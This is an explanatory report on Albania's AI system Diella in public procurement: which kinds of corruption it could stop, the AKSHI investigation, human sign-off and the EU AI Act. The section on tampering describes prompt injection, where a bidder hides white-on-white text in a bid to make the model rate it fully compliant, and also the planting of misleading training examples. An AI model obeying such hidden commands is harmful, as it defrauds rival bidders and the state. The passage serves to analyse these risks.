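Official dates for the start of AI in procurement conflict. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* describes the signing of an agreement for UNOPS, the United Nations' project and procurement office, to give the Central Purchasing Operator six months of technical support. At the signing, the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, set a target of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. The account is undated, but Rama said in November 2026 that UNOPS was assisting the operator, so the signing was probably in 2026 and the target is probably autumn 2027. However, the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi*, published on 7 October 2026, quoted Ibrahimaj as saying that use of AI would begin "within autumn", which would normally mean autumn 2026.

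The headline may have dropped the words "next year", or Ibrahimaj may have meant a smaller tool that could start earlier. For the full system, 2027 is much more believable, because work on it had not begun by mid-November 2026 and the government had approved another bill to amend the procurement law only days before Rama's speech.

Other preparations were incomplete when Brojka surveyed them in May. Albania had no approved AI strategy, only a draft from August 2025. Some historical procurement data was not digital, and it was unclear whether the procurement agency's staff had any training in using AI for public administration. Brojka recommended adopting the strategy and checking data quality before any AI system handles a tender.

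## Whether Diella can curb corruption, and who answers for its decisions

Rama gave Diella a role in tenders mainly to fight corruption. No tender appears to have used it yet, so there are no results to judge. But the plans are detailed enough to work out which kinds of corruption the software could stop and who would be responsible if it went wrong.

### The case for software

Rama told the New York Times in January 2026 that fair dealing is difficult in Albania because it is a country "where we are all related", according to Jakes, in *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*. An official may have to judge a bid from a cousin's firm. Software has no family to favor or protect from threats, and nobody can sway it with a job offer. It can also check the last bid of the day against the same criteria as the first.

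Software can also record each step. This might deter corruption even if the software never catches anyone, because an official who changes a draft would know the system had saved the change under their name. The experts Brojka consulted thought AI could limit outside influence on evaluations by making it clearer who has access to a tender and how officials process the documents.

These are good arguments, though equal treatment takes some engineering. Unlike a fixed rule for checking a tax certificate, a language model can score the same document differently on different runs.

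Rama promised that Diella would deliver tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). But even if nobody can bribe the software, the people who decide what to buy, the firms that bid and the officials who sign can still be corrupt.

### A rigged tender with an honest scorer

Suppose a ministry wants to buy 1,000 laptops. The price ceiling is €1 million, and the cheapest eligible bid wins. An official who wants Firm A to win adds two conditions. Bidders must have delivered at least 1,000 laptops under a single contract in the past two years, and they must have a repair centre within five kilometres of the ministry. Both sound sensible. Four firms bid:

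| Firm | Bid | Largest recent contract | Distance to repair centre | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €980,000 | 1,200 laptops | 2 km | Eligible |
| B | €790,000 | 700 laptops | 3 km | Excluded |
| C | €810,000 | 1,500 laptops | 9 km | Excluded |
| D | €840,000 | 400 laptops | 12 km | Excluded |

The software checks every document correctly, applies the same rules to all four firms, and picks Firm A, the only eligible bidder. The state pays €190,000 more than Firm B would have charged. Firm A could pay the official €50,000 for the two conditions and still be €140,000 better off than if it had matched Firm B's price.

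Rama cites Albania's low share of contracts with only one bid, but even this tender would look competitive by that measure, because it attracted four bids.

Diella might help if it drafted the criteria itself, as AKSHI planned in 2025. An auditor could then compare its draft with the final version and ask who added the five-kilometre rule. But the official could avoid this check by putting the rule into the ministry's description of its needs before Diella drafts the criteria.

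Other kinds of rigging leave different traces:

| Method | What a check of the records could find |
|---|---|
| A forged tax certificate | A mismatch with the tax register |
| Conditions written for one firm | Hardly any suppliers that meet them |
| An inflated price ceiling | A gap between the ceiling and recent prices |
| Sham bids from friendly firms | The same firms repeatedly losing to each other |
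| Threats that make a rival drop its appeal | A withdrawal that looks voluntary |
| Cash for an official after the award | Nothing |
| A deal made without a tender | Nothing, if the software only sees tenders |

The planned link to more than 40 public registers should make the forged certificate easy to catch. Tailored conditions, inflated ceilings and sham bids are harder to detect because the software has to compare many tenders, and the older ones may be corrupt too. If ministries have been paying €980 per laptop for years because of the same trick, €980 will look like the normal price. Brojka warns that a system trained on such data would repeat the old favouritism and help to legitimise it. She recommends removing tenders flagged for corruption from the training data, but undetected corrupt tenders would remain.

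Software that scores bids cannot assess deals made without a tender, and such deals can be large. In *Albania's EU Accession Sprint*, a policy brief by experts from four European think tanks, Zweers, Bechev and colleagues (2025) write that Albania bypassed procurement procedures when it gave Jared Kushner's investment company strategic investor status for a resort on the island of Sazan.

Other countries already use automated checks. Brojka's examples include Alice, which Brazil's comptroller general developed to detect fraud in real time, an early-warning system for suspicious tenders built by citizens and academics in Spain, and AI that Portugal's Court of Auditors uses in its audits. She gives no figures for how much fraud any of them prevented, so they are weak evidence that Diella would reduce it. In all three cases, people who check the buyers control the software, whereas the Albanian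 government would use Diella to check its own purchases.

### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office against corruption and organised crime, took action against eight people in an investigation of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. It placed the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that prosecutors suspected both of belonging to a criminal group that rigged the agency's tenders. The group's alleged leaders, the businessmen Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj, evaded arrest at the time. The other four were a senior Tirana police official and three businessmen, whom prosecutors accused of helping through fictitious invoices and sham bids.

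By August 2026 the investigation covered 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated tender values and used threats and violence against competitors. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) attributes this to an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, which also reported alleged cash kickbacks hidden in wine boxes.

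A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later overturned part of what SPAK had requested. French authorities arrested Beqiraj on 24 July 2026, after he flew a light aircraft into restricted airspace near a nuclear power plant. Agasi was arrested on 26 August in the Albanian port city of Durrës.

These remain allegations, and in mid-August OCCRP reported that prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused. The High Court has since replaced Karçanaj's house arrest with twice-monthly reporting to the authorities and a ban on leaving the country, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* of 3 November. She reported again on 17 November, according to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026). As of early December, there is no public sign of an indictment or a trial.

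The tenders under investigation did not include Diella's development, so the case is no evidence that anyone bought or built Diella corruptly. But it shows the limits of checking documents. Suppose Firm B appeals against the laptop tender, and someone threatens its owner until she withdraws. The file would contain a valid, signed withdrawal. Software that unfreezes tenders after complaints might then let the tender proceed in Firm A's favour. At best it could detect that Firm A's rivals keep withdrawing, and the police would have to find out why.

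AKSHI also handled some of its contracts as state secrets. Recording each step would do little to curb corruption in those contracts, because losing firms and journalists could not read the record. Tirana Times' *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025), a commentary on the case, notes that no oversight body except SPAK appears to have detected the alleged scheme.

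Asked about the case in January, Rama said it was necessary to "wait and see". Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told Jakes that the government had not interfered in the investigation, and he took the exposure of the alleged scheme as a sign that the government accepts corruption is a problem. That is a fair point about this case, but SPAK has faced political pressure over another one. The executive and the legislature attacked it directly when it sought to lift the parliamentary immunity of a high-level official whom a court had suspended, according to the European Commission's *2026 Rule of Law Report* (2026). If prosecutors catch corruption that software can't, their independence probably matters more to Albanian procurement than Diella does.

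### Who could tamper with the system

Kayser-Bril argues that Diella could make corruption safer for those who commit it. Rigging a tender normally requires officials and firms to collude, which is risky. If nobody outside can inspect the software, whoever controls it could change the code or plant misleading examples in the training data to make favoured firms win, without leaving a trace.

The government answers that Diella's decisions will be auditable and that people will make the final choices. Human sign-off weakens Kayser-Bril's argument, which he made when the government was still presenting Diella as choosing the winners. But the laptop tender shows that someone who controls the criteria can determine who wins without controlling the final choice.

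Whether an audit would catch tampering depends on who conducts it and what they can see. An auditor could rerun an old tender with the firms' names swapped. If a bid scores 90 under Firm A's name and 80 under Firm B's, the software favours Firm A. This test would miss an instruction that favours a firm without naming it, such as one to reward nearby repair centres, so the auditor would also need every past version of the software's instructions, stored where AKSHI cannot alter them. The government does not appear to have named anyone outside the agency who would have this access.

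Bidders could also tamper with Diella. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) warns that attackers may target it through stolen passwords or prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text that a language model reads. A firm could use white text on a white page of its bid to tell the model to rate the bid as fully compliant, and an official reading the page wouldn't see it.

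### What human sign-off is worth

EUISS recommends human sign-off for AI in procurement but doubts that it is enough, because the software will sort and frame the information that people use to decide. An official who reads only a summary of a bid won't notice what it leaves out. Jakes reported in January that Diella would soon summarise bids to help assess which firm was best qualified.

A heavy workload makes this worse. An expert who must approve 40 proposals in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each, which is hardly enough to check where a price ceiling came from. The government could make sign-off easier to trust by publishing how often experts change or reject the software's proposals. If they almost never do, either the software is very good or the experts have stopped checking, and planting a few deliberate errors would show which.

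An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a worry in the Western Balkans that political avatars will become convenient scapegoats. A Facebook user quoted by Tirana Times predicted that the stealing would continue "but now the blame will go to Diella".

Under the Constitutional Court's ruling, an official can't legally pass the blame to Diella, but it's less clear how officials and agencies would share it. Brojka points out that the amended procurement law doesn't specify which institution is liable if an AI system malfunctions. If a faulty price ceiling costs the state €200,000, the expert who signed it could say she relied on the tool the government gave her, and AKSHI could reply that approving the figure was her job.

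A losing bidder needs to know more than who signed. If Firm B were told, accurately, that it was excluded because its largest contract was for 700 laptops, it still wouldn't know why the ministry set the threshold at 1,000 or who proposed that number. Rama's promise to let losing firms go through the records page by page could meet this need if the records include the drafts and the reasons for changing them. Brojka offers an encouraging precedent from the Netherlands and other EU countries, where authorities had used AI to filter people's eligibility for social aid. They were able to trace how the software reached discriminatory results, explain this to citizens and then remove it.

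Records help a firm only if it can act on them. It needs time to appeal before the ministry signs the contract, someone who can overturn the result, and enough protection to appeal without fear. The allegations in the AKSHI case suggest that protection may be the hardest to provide.

### Whether the EU AI Act treats it as high-risk

EUISS counts public procurement among "high-risk applications" of AI, but the European Union's AI Act, which imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, doesn't list it as a high-risk use. The Act's closest entry, on access to essential services, includes software that public authorities use to judge whether people qualify for benefits, but not software that assesses companies' bids for public contracts.

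Brojka reads the Act similarly. She writes that a procurement system would fall under the high-risk rules if it carried out tasks on the list, but could still be exempt if it only did a narrow procedural task or prepared work for a person to review. Human sign-off, the government's main safeguard, could therefore also help keep Diella outside the strictest rules. A chatbot that deals with bidders would still have to tell them they are talking to AI.

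The Act does not yet bind Albania, though the country will have to adopt its rules as part of joining the EU. The government could apply the high-risk requirements to Diella voluntarily.

### What outside assessments say

A widely repeated finding appears to credit Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. According to Jakes's article as reprinted in Albania, experts from the German Council on Foreign Relations wrote this in December 2025. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, another version of the same New York Times story, also includes the claim.

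A policy brief by Zweers and colleagues says Albania created the post "to enhance the efficiency and impartiality" of its procurement decisions. It also describes Albania's compliance with EU standards as uneven. The brief cannot show whether Diella improved these decisions, because Diella was not yet in use in procurement when the team did its research in Tirana in early October 2025.

Diella may have done more against petty corruption. Jakes writes that it helps people apply for services online, replacing a system in which they paid bribes for documents and appointments. This is plausible, because people who download a certificate don't have to deal with a clerk who might expect a bribe. But the credit belongs mostly to e-Albania, not the chatbot.

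In its November 2025 report on Albania's progress towards EU membership, as quoted by Jakes, the European Commission found some progress but said corruption remained widespread in sensitive sectors. In July 2026 it wrote that corruption risks "continue to be prevalent" in the state police, public procurement and high-risk sectors, but it credited prosecutors at SPAK with positive results against high-level corruption.

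Rama cited a different assessment in his November speech, published by the Media and Information Agency. He said that SIGMA, a joint OECD and EU programme that assesses public administration, had given Albania 81 out of 100 for procurement, the highest score in the region. He added that small and medium-sized firms win 93% of Albanian contracts, compared with 46% in the EU, though he acknowledged that the EU's economy has a different structure. Neither figure contradicts the Commission's warning, because officials can rig individual tenders under good rules, and small firms can win rigged tenders.

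Albania has fallen in Transparency International's ranking of countries by perceived corruption, from 80th of 180 in 2024, according to EUISS, to 91st of 182 in the latest ranking, according to Brojka. The fall is weak evidence about Diella's effect, because Diella had no part in tenders and because a wave of arrests can make a country look more corrupt even as prosecutors reduce corruption.

The government could measure how well Diella prevents corruption by first introducing the software in half of the ministries, chosen at random. Before extending it to the rest, officials could compare what the two halves pay for the same laptops, how many bidders they exclude and how often losing firms win their appeals. Jakes writes that it is impossible to measure how much Diella has reduced corruption, because its purpose is to prevent corruption rather than detect it, but prevention can be measured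 if the government plans such a comparison.
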